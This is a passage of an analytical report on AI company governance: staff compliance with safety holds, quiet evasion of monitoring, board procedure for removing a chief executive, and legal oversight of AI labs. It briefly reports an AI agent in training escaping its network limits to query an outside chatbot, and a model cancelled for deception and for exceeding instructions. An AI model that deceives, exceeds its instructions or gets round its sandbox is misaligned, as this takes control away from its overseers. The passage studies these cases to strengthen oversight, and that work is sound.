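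Statements by individual employees that autumn suggest that some would have wanted companies to go further. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and who accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a team that tests its alignment work, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People with such views may resent a weak hold more than a strict one. But two outspoken researchers can't represent thousands of colleagues, and there appears to be no public survey of whether staff at a leading AI company thought a particular hold was fair.

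### Quiet non-compliance

Staff who dislike a safety rule can evade it without getting it reversed. For example, a researcher who finds monitoring slow might describe an experiment as exempt, split it into pieces too small to trigger a review, or copy the answers from the last risk form. Someone told to stop a training run might deliberately delay doing so.

Quiet non-compliance does not need the coordination that an open revolt does, since each person can start alone, at little risk and without an outside job offer. The company also learns that its decision has failed much later than it would after an open revolt, if at all, and the board may meanwhile go on reporting that the rule is in force. The workers in Greenberg's experiment who stole more after a badly explained pay cut were doing something similar.

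Even a little evasion can greatly weaken monitoring if it occurs in the experiments where dangerous incidents are concentrated. Suppose monitoring catches 90 per cent of dangerous incidents in the experiments it covers, and staff keep 10 per cent of experiments unmonitored. If incidents are spread evenly across experiments, the company still catches 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). If half of the incidents occur in the unmonitored experiments, it catches only 45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5). The second case is plausible because the most ambitious experiments may be both the most dangerous and the ones that monitoring slows most.

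Gaps and delays in safeguards are not in themselves evidence of evasion. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not require its monitoring for every training run that used tools, because it concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours.

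A month earlier, OpenAI had said that after its most serious kind of alert, staff should pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was that serious. The delay could have come from honest uncertainty, a technical problem or reluctance to interrupt an expensive run, and all three would look the same in a summary of the incident. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

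Companies can make a rule less dependent on cooperation by building it into their systems. OpenAI outlined its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, they include a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control operates in the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This removes one opportunity for delay, but a person must still recognise the problem and give the order.

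Other duties are harder to automate, because staff have to describe a model's weaknesses honestly, choose tests that might make their own project look bad and report their own mistakes. Someone can also declare that a rule does not apply, which was the worry behind the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review.

Bargaining power explains quiet non-compliance less well than it explains revolts, because even a junior engineer with no leverage can quietly ignore a rule. Self-interest is still a good explanation, since skipping steps saves time. Legitimacy should therefore matter most for duties that are tedious and hard to check, because people neither fear being caught neglecting them nor gain personally from doing them properly.

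### Eight developers and the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) examines how developers respond to duties under the EU AI Act. In November 2025, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos ran a 90-minute workshop on the Act at a start-up that makes AI systems for training and supporting industrial workers. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner took part. The company's products were not in the Act's high-risk class, which carries the strictest duties, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

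Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. The participants noted what they already did about each one, proposed ways to meet it, and then agreed on how much good each proposal would do and how much effort it would take. The table gives six examples.

| Requirement | How the developers saw it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging of events | Worth doing | It would let them trace errors that customers reported |
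| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Already done | The design made it clear, so they only had to document it |
| Human oversight of the system | Already done | They had built the product so that users kept control |
| Full technical documentation | Low value, high effort | Benefits beyond compliance were "negligible", and it would need constant updating |
| Formal risk management | Low value, high effort | They already dealt with risks while testing and debugging |
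| Data governance | Low value, high effort | They did not train their own models and could not tell what the rule required |

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers took a rule seriously when they could see that it helped users or themselves. They tended to regard rules that mainly helped auditors and regulators as box-ticking. Some participants changed their minds about regulation in general, and one wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". Four participants wanted to decide on and carry out such measures jointly with the governance officer, two wanted to help carry them out, and none wanted only to be told about them.

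The workshop gave participants about as much say as employees ever get over a legal duty, yet they still ranked documentation, risk management and data governance among the tasks least worth their time. Taking part helped them notice where a rule matched something they wanted, but it did not make the other rules useful to them. This is discouraging for safety work at larger companies, because much of that work is done so that someone else can check it. On the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. If researchers see those documents as paperwork for reviewers, they may write them badly.

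The study is too small to establish how common these attitudes are. Seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Even with a random sample of developers, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 47 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The participants were colleagues at one firm that already held two international certifications for managing security and AI. The colleague responsible for compliance asked the questions, which may have made them more polite about compliance. The ratings were a group consensus, so they would not show a lone dissenter's view.

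The study had no comparison group that received the same rules as an order, so it can't show that the workshop improved anything. The follow-up lasted eight weeks. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos infer from the developers' attitudes that superficial compliance is a risk, but they did not find anyone evading a rule.

### Thresholds set in advance

A hold should be easier to excuse, and therefore to accept, if the company published the conditions for it before the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to how stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

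Staff can also learn from a threshold how a hold will end. In August 2026 the Astra researchers knew that work would speed up once they had the required safeguards, so they could pursue those safeguards instead of only complaining. Staff don't have that option under an ad hoc order to wait until the leadership feels comfortable.

OpenAI's two holds are close to a test of this. The Critical threshold was public long before Astra approached it, and crossing it automatically triggered measures such as compulsory monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for exceeding instructions. The framework's capability thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so they gave the GPT-6.1 team no standard for how much deception was too much. But nobody measured staff's willingness to accept either hold, and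 the first came just after a break-in that had given everyone a vivid reason for caution.

The comparison with stock exchanges is also weak because everyone can see a share price, whereas deciding whether a model has "critical" abilities takes judgement. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out that level, and a frustrated researcher could have objected that one can rarely rule anything out. Most companies leave even more room for dispute. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they examined scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Staff are likely to notice that a hold under such a rule is still largely an ad hoc decision.

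Thresholds also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regarded its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. In a milder statement, OpenAI called for an approach that builds on the current framework and goes beyond it. Either way, a team may meet every published condition and then learn of another. People who had relied on the published conditions could find this more unfair than a hold at a company that had never published any, because it breaks an expectation the company created.

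Exceptions cause a similar problem. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Staff who want to end a hold can therefore point to a competitor's release instead of arguing that their own model is safe. The promise of public acknowledgement at least makes it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly.

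Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit on risk gives outsiders a reference point, so they can see when a company weakens it. This may be the most dependable benefit of a published threshold. They also found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that observers could not easily distinguish this from sensible revision without a record of changes. Employees deciding whether to trust the next hold face the same difficulty. A dated list of changes with reasons would help them and take the company little effort.

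An experiment could test whether publishing thresholds in advance also makes holds easier to accept. Researchers could describe the same hold, with the same delay and test results, to several hundred AI developers, and tell a random half that the company had published the threshold a year earlier. They would learn more by asking participants how honestly their colleagues would carry out the hold than by asking whether participants approved of it.

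## Notice, secrecy and timing when acting against a senior insider

A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it has to decide whether to tell that person before it acts. Notice and a hearing let the chief executive correct the board's mistakes, and make staff more likely to see the decision as fair. But notice also gives the chief executive time to win over directors, pressure witnesses or delete messages. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman for this reason.

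Witnesses were also at risk. Altman would probably have recognised Murati, who worked directly under him, as the main source of the memo's screenshots, and one section of the memo already alleged "subtle retaliation" after she had given feedback. But secrecy meant that the board did not hear Altman's answer and that staff and partners were unprepared.

### When openness is worth the risk

Let b be the probability that the accused person blocks an open process before it is complete. Let s be the probability that a decision holds if the open process is completed, and t the probability that a decision made in secret holds. The open process then succeeds with probability (1 − b)s, so it is the better choice when

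(1 − b)s > t

or, rearranged, when b < 1 − t/s. If s = 0.8 and t = 0.3, openness wins unless b exceeds 0.625. The table shows how this limit moves. All the numbers are invented.

| Open decision holds once made (s) | Secret decision holds (t) | Openness is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No value of b |

A board could estimate b better than s or t. The value of b depends partly on legal questions, such as whether the chief executive can replace directors or call a shareholder meeting, which a lawyer can answer from the company's documents. It also depends on how the chief executive has treated critics before. There are too few past removals to estimate s or t, but only the ratio between s and t matters. If b is 0.5, a fair process has to make the decision at least twice as likely to hold, and directors can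 discuss whether that is plausible without agreeing on exact figures.

Directors may exaggerate b because secrecy spares them an unpleasant conversation. Courts guard against a similar temptation when someone asks for an order without notifying the other side. Lexplug's *Reno Air Racing Association, Inc. v. McCord* summarises a trademark dispute in which an appeal court found such an order improper because the association had no specific evidence that McCord himself was likely to destroy or hide the merchandise. A board should likewise base its estimate of b on what its own chief executive has done.

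The formula measures only whether a decision lasts. A secret dismissal based on a false accusation counts as a success if nobody reverses it. If the accused answers convincingly and the board drops the matter, the open process has worked, so b should not include that possibility.

The board can also suspend the person without warning and hold the hearing immediately afterwards. Suspension removes the person's access to records and authority over witnesses, which lowers b, although a revolt against the suspension could still stop the process. If suspending first cut b from 0.5 to 0.2 and s from 0.8 to 0.75, the chance of success would rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

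### A founder removed without warning

In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court left in place a removal that had been planned in secret. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, which makes software for energy traders, in 1984, and he still owned most of its common shares. The company had missed its financial targets for years. In October 2012 the other four directors decided to replace him with Raymond Hood, who was one of the four, and asked outside lawyers to draft the resolution. They gave Klaassen no warning because he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. They told him at a regular board meeting on 1 November and voted immediately.

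Klaassen sued and lost. The court held that directors need no notice of a regular meeting or of its agenda. Special meetings do require notice, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*, a law firm commentary on the case, says the judgment strongly implies that the notice must list the specific items. The operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so a board there that calls a special meeting to remove a chief executive who is also a director may have to tell that person the meeting's purpose in advance.

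Hood had also emailed Klaassen a false reason for inviting the company's general counsel to the meeting. The court did not approve of the deception, but said it would make the removal voidable at most, meaning valid unless a court set it aside. Klaassen had lost the right to object by acting for months as though he accepted his removal. The trial court found that the email had not affected whether he attended, so the lie gained the directors nothing and gave Klaassen another ground for suing them. Directors who need secrecy should stay silent instead of inventing a cover story.

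Klaassen claimed the directors' real fear was that he would use the time to change the board's membership. In an earlier Delaware case, *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems*, the trial court ruled a removal ineffective partly because the directors had tricked the chief executive into attending a special meeting. With notice, he could have called a shareholder meeting to remove them first. So the law may protect a chief executive's opportunity to block a removal, even though that opportunity is what the board fears. The Delaware Supreme Court left open whether that line of cases is still good law.

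Secrecy didn't prevent retaliation at Allegro either. Within a month of his dismissal, Klaassen had told ExxonMobil, a major client, that the company was dysfunctional, and he criticised its managers at events he held for employees. The following June he used his shares to vote out one of the directors who had dismissed him, and the trial court upheld that vote. Two directors had warned him in September, before the dismissal, that his job was at risk. A general warning like this is a useful compromise for a board, because it gives a chief executive the chance to improve without revealing when the board might act.

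### How courts balance notice and urgency

American courts face the same conflict when a public body takes away someone's job or income. The Constitution's due process clauses forbid the government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without fair procedures. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over stopping a man's disability payments, set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is enough:

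- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden of those safeguards

The Court decided that Eldridge was not entitled to a full hearing before his payments stopped. Under its test, a safeguard is roughly worth having if the harm from a mistake, multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the chance of one, is greater than the burden it imposes. The test accounts for the danger of acting against an innocent person, which the earlier formula leaves out.

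Dismissal usually requires more. *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill et al* (1985) concerned a security guard, James Loudermill, whom a school board had dismissed for stating on his job application that he had no felony conviction. He said he had thought his conviction was for a lesser offence, which was plausible because his sentence had been suspended. The U.S. Supreme Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for good cause must first get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. It reasoned that dismissal may not be the right response even when the facts are clear, and that the employee's best chance to argue this is before the decision takes effect. The hearing can be brief because it only needs to check that there are reasonable grounds for dismissal. If keeping the employee at work would be dangerous, the employer can suspend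 them with pay.

In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a university to suspend an employee, even without pay, before hearing his side. Police had arrested Richard Homar, a campus police officer, in a drug raid and charged him with a felony, and the university suspended him immediately. The Court accepted this because an independent body had found grounds for the charge, and because a short delay could help Homar by giving the university time to get better information. But prosecutors dropped the charges within a week, and officials didn't hear his side for another 17 days. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether that was too slow.

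The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988) is an even closer parallel to an AI company because it concerned the head of an institution whose failure would hurt outsiders. After a grand jury charged a bank's president with making false statements to the regulator, the regulator suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting it and a decision within another 60 days. The Court unanimously upheld this timetable, noting that a suspended officer also has an interest in avoiding "excessive haste".

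Emergency court orders follow a similar pattern under the federal rule reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026). A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order must state why the judge gave no notice. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period, and the court must hold a hearing as early as possible. The party requesting the order must normally also put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong.

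The due process cases bind only public bodies. Mallen ran a private bank, but he had constitutional protection because a federal agency suspended him. A private board's duties to a chief executive come from its bylaws, the employment contract and company law, which often let it dismiss the executive without giving a reason. A board can still use the courts' reasoning, because judges have spent decades working out how to act quickly without abandoning fairness.

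### Preparing in private

A board preparing to act against a senior insider should first get original documents and speak to people who saw the events themselves, because a mistake that staff discover later would discredit the true allegations too. But each interview adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 10 people independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). With 30 people it is 60 per cent. Directors should therefore interview only enough people to establish reasonable grounds before a suspension, and interview the rest afterwards.

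The board also needs its own outside lawyers, since the general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. At Allegro, Klaassen twice asked the general counsel whether the board could dismiss him. Outside lawyers can check the rules on meetings and votes and assess the evidence independently of the accusers. In the cases of Homar and the bank president, criminal charges provided that independent assessment. A law firm paid by the board is less independent than a grand jury, so the board should choose a firm that does no other work for the company or its directors.

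Before voting, the directors should find a successor who will defend the decision in public. They should show the candidate the evidence and ask what they would tell staff on the first morning. OpenAI's directors could have done this with Murati. The best candidates are often close to the chief executive, which makes this conversation the riskiest part of the preparation, so it should come last. It also gives the board its best evidence about s and t. If nobody whom staff respect will defend the removal after seeing the evidence, the board should expect it to fail.

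Choosing a director as successor, as Allegro did, keeps the secret within the board. But Klaassen then alleged that Hood had voted for the removal because he wanted the job. A director who hopes to take over, or who made the accusations, should stay out of the vote if enough other directors remain to decide.

### From suspension to published findings

Suspending the chief executive before deciding on dismissal makes the hearing genuine, because the board can still decide to keep them without having to reverse a dismissal. The suspension should be on full pay, remove access to company systems and end on a fixed date. The board should also write down why it gave no warning, as a judge must in an emergency order. Writing this down helps the directors notice if their only reason is convenience.

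Suspending a chief executive gives them days to rally supporters, and staff may assume that the board has already decided. Some executives' contracts let them resign with a large payment if the company takes away their duties, so lawyers need to check the contract first. An abrupt dismissal avoids some of these problems, but it leaves the board defending a final decision before anyone has tested the evidence.

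The board should call the main partner within minutes of the suspension. Word of an earlier call might reach the chief executive, while a later one would let the partner make plans based on news reports. The board and the successor should explain who is in charge, confirm that contracts will continue and say when the hearing will take place. They can ask the partner not to take sides publicly until then. They should get legal advice before asking it to promise not to hire the company's staff, because US antitrust law restricts such agreements.

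Staff need specific reasons on the same day, since the research on workplaces found that vague explanations help little. Citing only "a loss of confidence" leaves employees guessing, so the board should give a reason they can weigh, such as "Two statements to the board about safety testing conflict with the test records." The board should describe such claims as allegations under investigation and say what it is not alleging, for instance that no money is missing. Managers should hear shortly before their teams do so they can answer questions.

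A board at a leading AI company should aim to give the chief executive a hearing within three or four days, even if the full investigation takes a month. The bank regulator's timetable allowed up to 90 days, but OpenAI's staff forced a reversal in five days. The board should also give the chief executive the evidence in writing before the hearing. At Homar's first meeting, officials didn't mention a confession that the police attributed to him, so he couldn't answer it.

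In Loudermill's case, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in a separate opinion that employees should be able to question witnesses at a hearing before losing their wages if the testimony is seriously in dispute. But a junior employee might never testify under those conditions against the most powerful person in the company. As a compromise, the board's lawyers could put the chief executive's questions to the witness in private and record the answers. The board should also move witnesses out of the chief executive's chain of command, and keep them out of it if he or she returns.

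The board should publish the findings of its investigation, and it should promise to do so before it knows what they are. Otherwise, it could choose to publish only results that suit it. Announcing a publication date early also gives undecided staff a reason to wait before signing a protest letter. If the investigation clears the chief executive, publishing the findings repairs some of the harm to his or her reputation.

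### What a board may have to leave out

Boards often give vague reasons because their lawyers advise it, and the legal risks are real. The table covers the most common risks in the United States, though details vary by state and contract.

| Limit | What the board may have to withhold | What it can usually still say |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation law | Accusations it can't support | Dated facts from documents, and that the person disputes them |
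| Confidentiality for witnesses | Names, and details that would identify a source | Which allegations have support from documents |
| A contract that bars criticism of the executive | Opinions about character, and the terms of departure | Who is in charge, and what the contract permits both sides to confirm |
| Lawyer–client privilege | The lawyers' advice | The facts they found, in a separate document written for publication |
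| Security and trade secrets | How a model could be misused, or how it works | That a required test was incomplete, and on what date |

Publicly calling an executive dishonest without saying how can harm that person's reputation as much as a detailed charge, and a court may treat it as implying facts that the board must prove. A specific statement is easier to defend and more persuasive to staff, for example that the executive reported a test as complete on 3 May but the records show it ended on 12 May. Even a defensible statement can mislead if it omits the executive's explanation.

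Some legal rules reward silence. Loudermill also complained that the accusation of dishonesty had hung over him for months, but this claim failed because he hadn't alleged that the board published its reasons. An employer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore say as little as possible. A board that depends on its staff's cooperation has to weigh the legal protection of silence against the risk of losing the staff.

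If the strongest evidence must stay confidential, the board could let several respected employees read it and tell their colleagues whether it justifies a suspension. Anthropic's promise to show staff its unredacted risk reports is a precedent. The readers should include some who admire the chief executive, since the people most likely to protest would trust their opinion most. These readers might disagree with the board, but it is better for the directors to learn that while they can still lift the suspension.

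### An invented case

Suppose an AI company has 700 employees. On 3 May its chief executive tells the board that a new model has passed an outside security test, and the board allows a release on 6 May. Later that month the head of testing tells a director that the test did not end until 12 May and that the model failed two parts of it. The board could proceed as follows.

| When | What the board does |
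|---|---|
| Two weeks before acting | Two directors compare the board's minutes with the original test records and interview the head of testing |
| Ten days before | They hire an independent law firm, which finds reasonable grounds and checks the rules for the next regular meeting |
| Two days before | They show the evidence to the chief operating officer, who agrees to take over and drafts her own message to staff |
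| Monday, 8:00 am | The board suspends the chief executive for 14 days on full pay and gives him the evidence in writing |
| 8:15 am | The chair and the acting chief executive call the company's computing supplier |
| 9:00 am | They brief managers, then tell all staff about the conflicting dates and Thursday's hearing |
| Thursday | The board hears the chief executive, who brings a lawyer |
| Day 14 | The board decides whether to dismiss him |
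| Day 30 | It publishes the findings |

At the hearing, the chief executive might produce a message from 2 May in which the tester wrongly told him that the model had passed. The board should then reinstate him and publish that fact. The intervention would have ended without a removal, but for a good reason, and the company would know that it needs to fix how it reports test results.

Other outcomes would be real failures. The chief operating officer might warn her boss on Saturday, giving him two days to lobby directors. The supplier might offer everyone jobs on Monday afternoon, before the board has heard his defence. Staff might believe the evidence and still think that one false statement doesn't justify losing the leader they came to work for, especially if a share sale is due that month.

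Suppose success depends on five things: the secret is kept, the successor stands firm, the supplier waits, the staff wait, and the evidence holds up at the hearing. If each has a 90 per cent chance and they are independent, all five happen only 59 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a job offer from the supplier would make both the staff and the successor less likely to hold firm. A suspended chief executive also keeps his rights as a shareholder. If he controls enough votes, he can replace directors on Tuesday, before they hear the case. Klaassen replaced directors seven months after his removal.

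## Outside authority in place of staff and partner consent

All this preparation assumes that a board has to win over staff and partners. One objection is that a safety check doesn't work if it needs the approval of the people it restrains. If a bank let its traders vote on their own risk limits, for example, the limits would apply only when nobody wanted to exceed them.

Staff and investors also don't represent the public. If a dangerous model harms people, most of the victims will have had no influence over the company as employees or shareholders. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's 770 employees in 2023 were a tiny and unusually well-paid part of that group.

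### Whether acceptance amounts to a veto

The usual reply is that a board's decision needs acceptance to last, but the board's right to decide doesn't come from that acceptance. Similarly, a court doesn't get its right to evict a tenant from its bailiffs, but it needs them to carry out the eviction.

This answers the moral half of the objection, since a board can be right when its staff are wrong, but it doesn't answer the practical half. If a board can carry out only the decisions that staff accept, staff have a veto, whatever the source of the board's rights. Suppose a safety committee wants to hold back ten models over several years, and staff would tolerate only seven of the holds. The other three probably concern the models with the most money at stake. Those may also be the most capable and dangerous, so the committee could fail to hold back the models that most threaten the public.

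The reply works better if people accept the decision-maker in advance instead of approving each decision. Before a match, footballers agree to have a referee, and they don't vote on fouls. An employee who joins a company knowing that a committee can stop any release has similarly accepted the committee. A hearing then lets staff correct the committee's mistakes without giving them a right to refuse its decisions. The committee has worked as a check if it lifts a hold because engineers showed that a test was faulty, but not if it does so because they threatened to resign. Outsiders may not be able to tell which happened.

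But acceptance on the first day of a job may not last once a decision costs someone a million dollars or, as Skitka's research suggests, offends their moral convictions. For such decisions, a board may need support from someone whom staff and partners can't threaten.

### Orders to stop and orders to carry on

Outside authorities are much better at stopping an activity than at keeping it going. If a regulator forbids a release and staff walk out in protest, the model is still unreleased, and the company would break the law by releasing it to placate them.

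A board that removes a chief executive, by contrast, needs people to keep working under the successor. American courts don't order employees to work for an employer they want to leave. Courts can hold a supplier to its contract, but a lawsuit over computing power could take months, and the company needs the computers every day. Outside authority should therefore protect holds and withdrawals better than removals.

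An order that binds one company doesn't stop its researchers from leaving to build a similar model at a competitor. A rule that binds every leading company makes leaving less useful, because researchers would face the same restriction at another leading company. In Granovetter's terms, such a rule should raise the thresholds of staff who would leave to get the model released.

### What the attorneys general obtained at OpenAI

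OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing it in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, both agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

Several of these protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company it controls. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between the two to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model or AI system. It also reviews how the company develops models, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly say that the committee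 can stop a training run.

The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. At least one other nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The remaining nonprofit directors may sit on both boards, so the same people can be responsible for the business and for the body that restrains it.

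The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

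Not For Private Gain's *November Update* calls the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety matters "a critical foundational requirement". But Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified that the committee has twice requested a delay, which is some evidence against this, but nobody resisted, so the requests didn't test the committee's power.

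Suppose the committee now halts a very valuable model, and most of the staff threaten to join a competitor unless it relents. The company can't properly release the model without the committee's agreement, but staff could press the nonprofit's directors to replace the committee's members while leaving its powers intact. The memorandum requires notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. The four events that require 21 days' notice also don't include the resignation of the nonprofit's own directors, which OpenAI's staff demanded in 2023. Delaware's broader rule might cover these changes, but it gives Jennings only notice, not a veto.

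An attorney general could go to court if directors gave way to protect the share price, because directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' finances on safety matters. The directors could reply that a walkout would hand the research to a less careful competitor. That argument is about the mission and may be correct, so the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. A court case would also take far longer than a revolt like the one in 2023.

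The memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general. If a supplier delayed new computing capacity to force a release, Bonta couldn't use the memorandum to make the supplier deliver. The terms protect better against a slower process in which investors persuade the nonprofit to give up its rights permanently, because three weeks is enough time for an attorney general to ask a judge to intervene.

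### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on private trustees instead of a public official. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later.

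*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others even if they had all agreed.

The trustees can't order anyone to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing for its planned stock-market listing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. To stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with others who agreed.

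Investors have been able to overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch", because it allows a supermajority of stockholders to dismiss the guardians, and note that its full details aren't public. Older documents give some of the thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that amending the certificate to change the trust's powers required the approval of at least 75 per cent of the board and a stockholder vote. Longterm Wiki gives one of the stockholder thresholds as 85 per cent of voting power. Once the trust had chosen three of the five directors, those three could have blocked such an amendment, because the other two made up only 40 per cent of the board.

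The certificate in force in October 2026 contained no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent. The analysis by loops therefore infers that the kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Staff and investors can't judge how secure the trustees are without seeing that agreement.

The planned listing would change who holds the votes. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would get a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Other employees would get shares with votes on only a few matters. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, would mainly hold shares with no vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,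 2026). The founders' share would disappear once their company had included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive, public shareholders couldn't vote them out. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff, who are the most likely to revolt, could together defeat the trust lawfully without resigning. That would give staff part of the veto that the objection to consent warns about.

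A vote has advantages over a walkout because it takes longer, which gives the directors time to explain themselves, and it can be secret. But employees who lost the vote could still leave, and partners could still withhold computing power because the trust has no authority over them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a dispute with a major supplier would be very serious.

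### What the statutes allow

Three recent laws give public authorities some power over the largest AI developers. The table lists the provisions most relevant to whether a safety intervention stays in place.

| Law | When it applies | What authorities can do | What whistleblowers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Receive reports of serious incidents; seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework | Staff responsible for the most serious risks can report dangers or breaches to the attorney general, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |
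| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Receive incident reports within 72 hours; seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Use the state's general protections, since the Act creates no special channel |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 | Test a model, demand safeguards, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market; impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Report breaches under the EU's general whistleblower rules |

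Neither American law lets an official stop a release. New York's legislature voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

SB 53 still gives a hold some support, because a company whose published framework requires the hold would break the law by lifting it to placate staff. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about a thousandth of the value of the OpenAI share sale at stake in November 2023. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

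The European Commission is in a much stronger position. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.2 billion, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. A walkout wouldn't lift a Commission order, and if staff moved to a competitor, its models would be subject to the same law in Europe. But the order would cover only the EU market, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its American offices.

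None of the three laws can make staff stay or force a supplier to deliver computing power. Whistleblower rules don't protect a board from a revolt, but they could give it better evidence. If an executive responsible for managing safety risks believed that her chief executive had misreported a safety review, she might now be able to report this to California's attorney general, provided the false report broke the company's framework. Staff would find it harder to dismiss an official finding as a grudge than a memo by a director who voted on removing the chief executive. The finding would have to come before the removal, though, because no investigation could finish during a revolt.

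Governments can also exert pressure without a specific law. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer.

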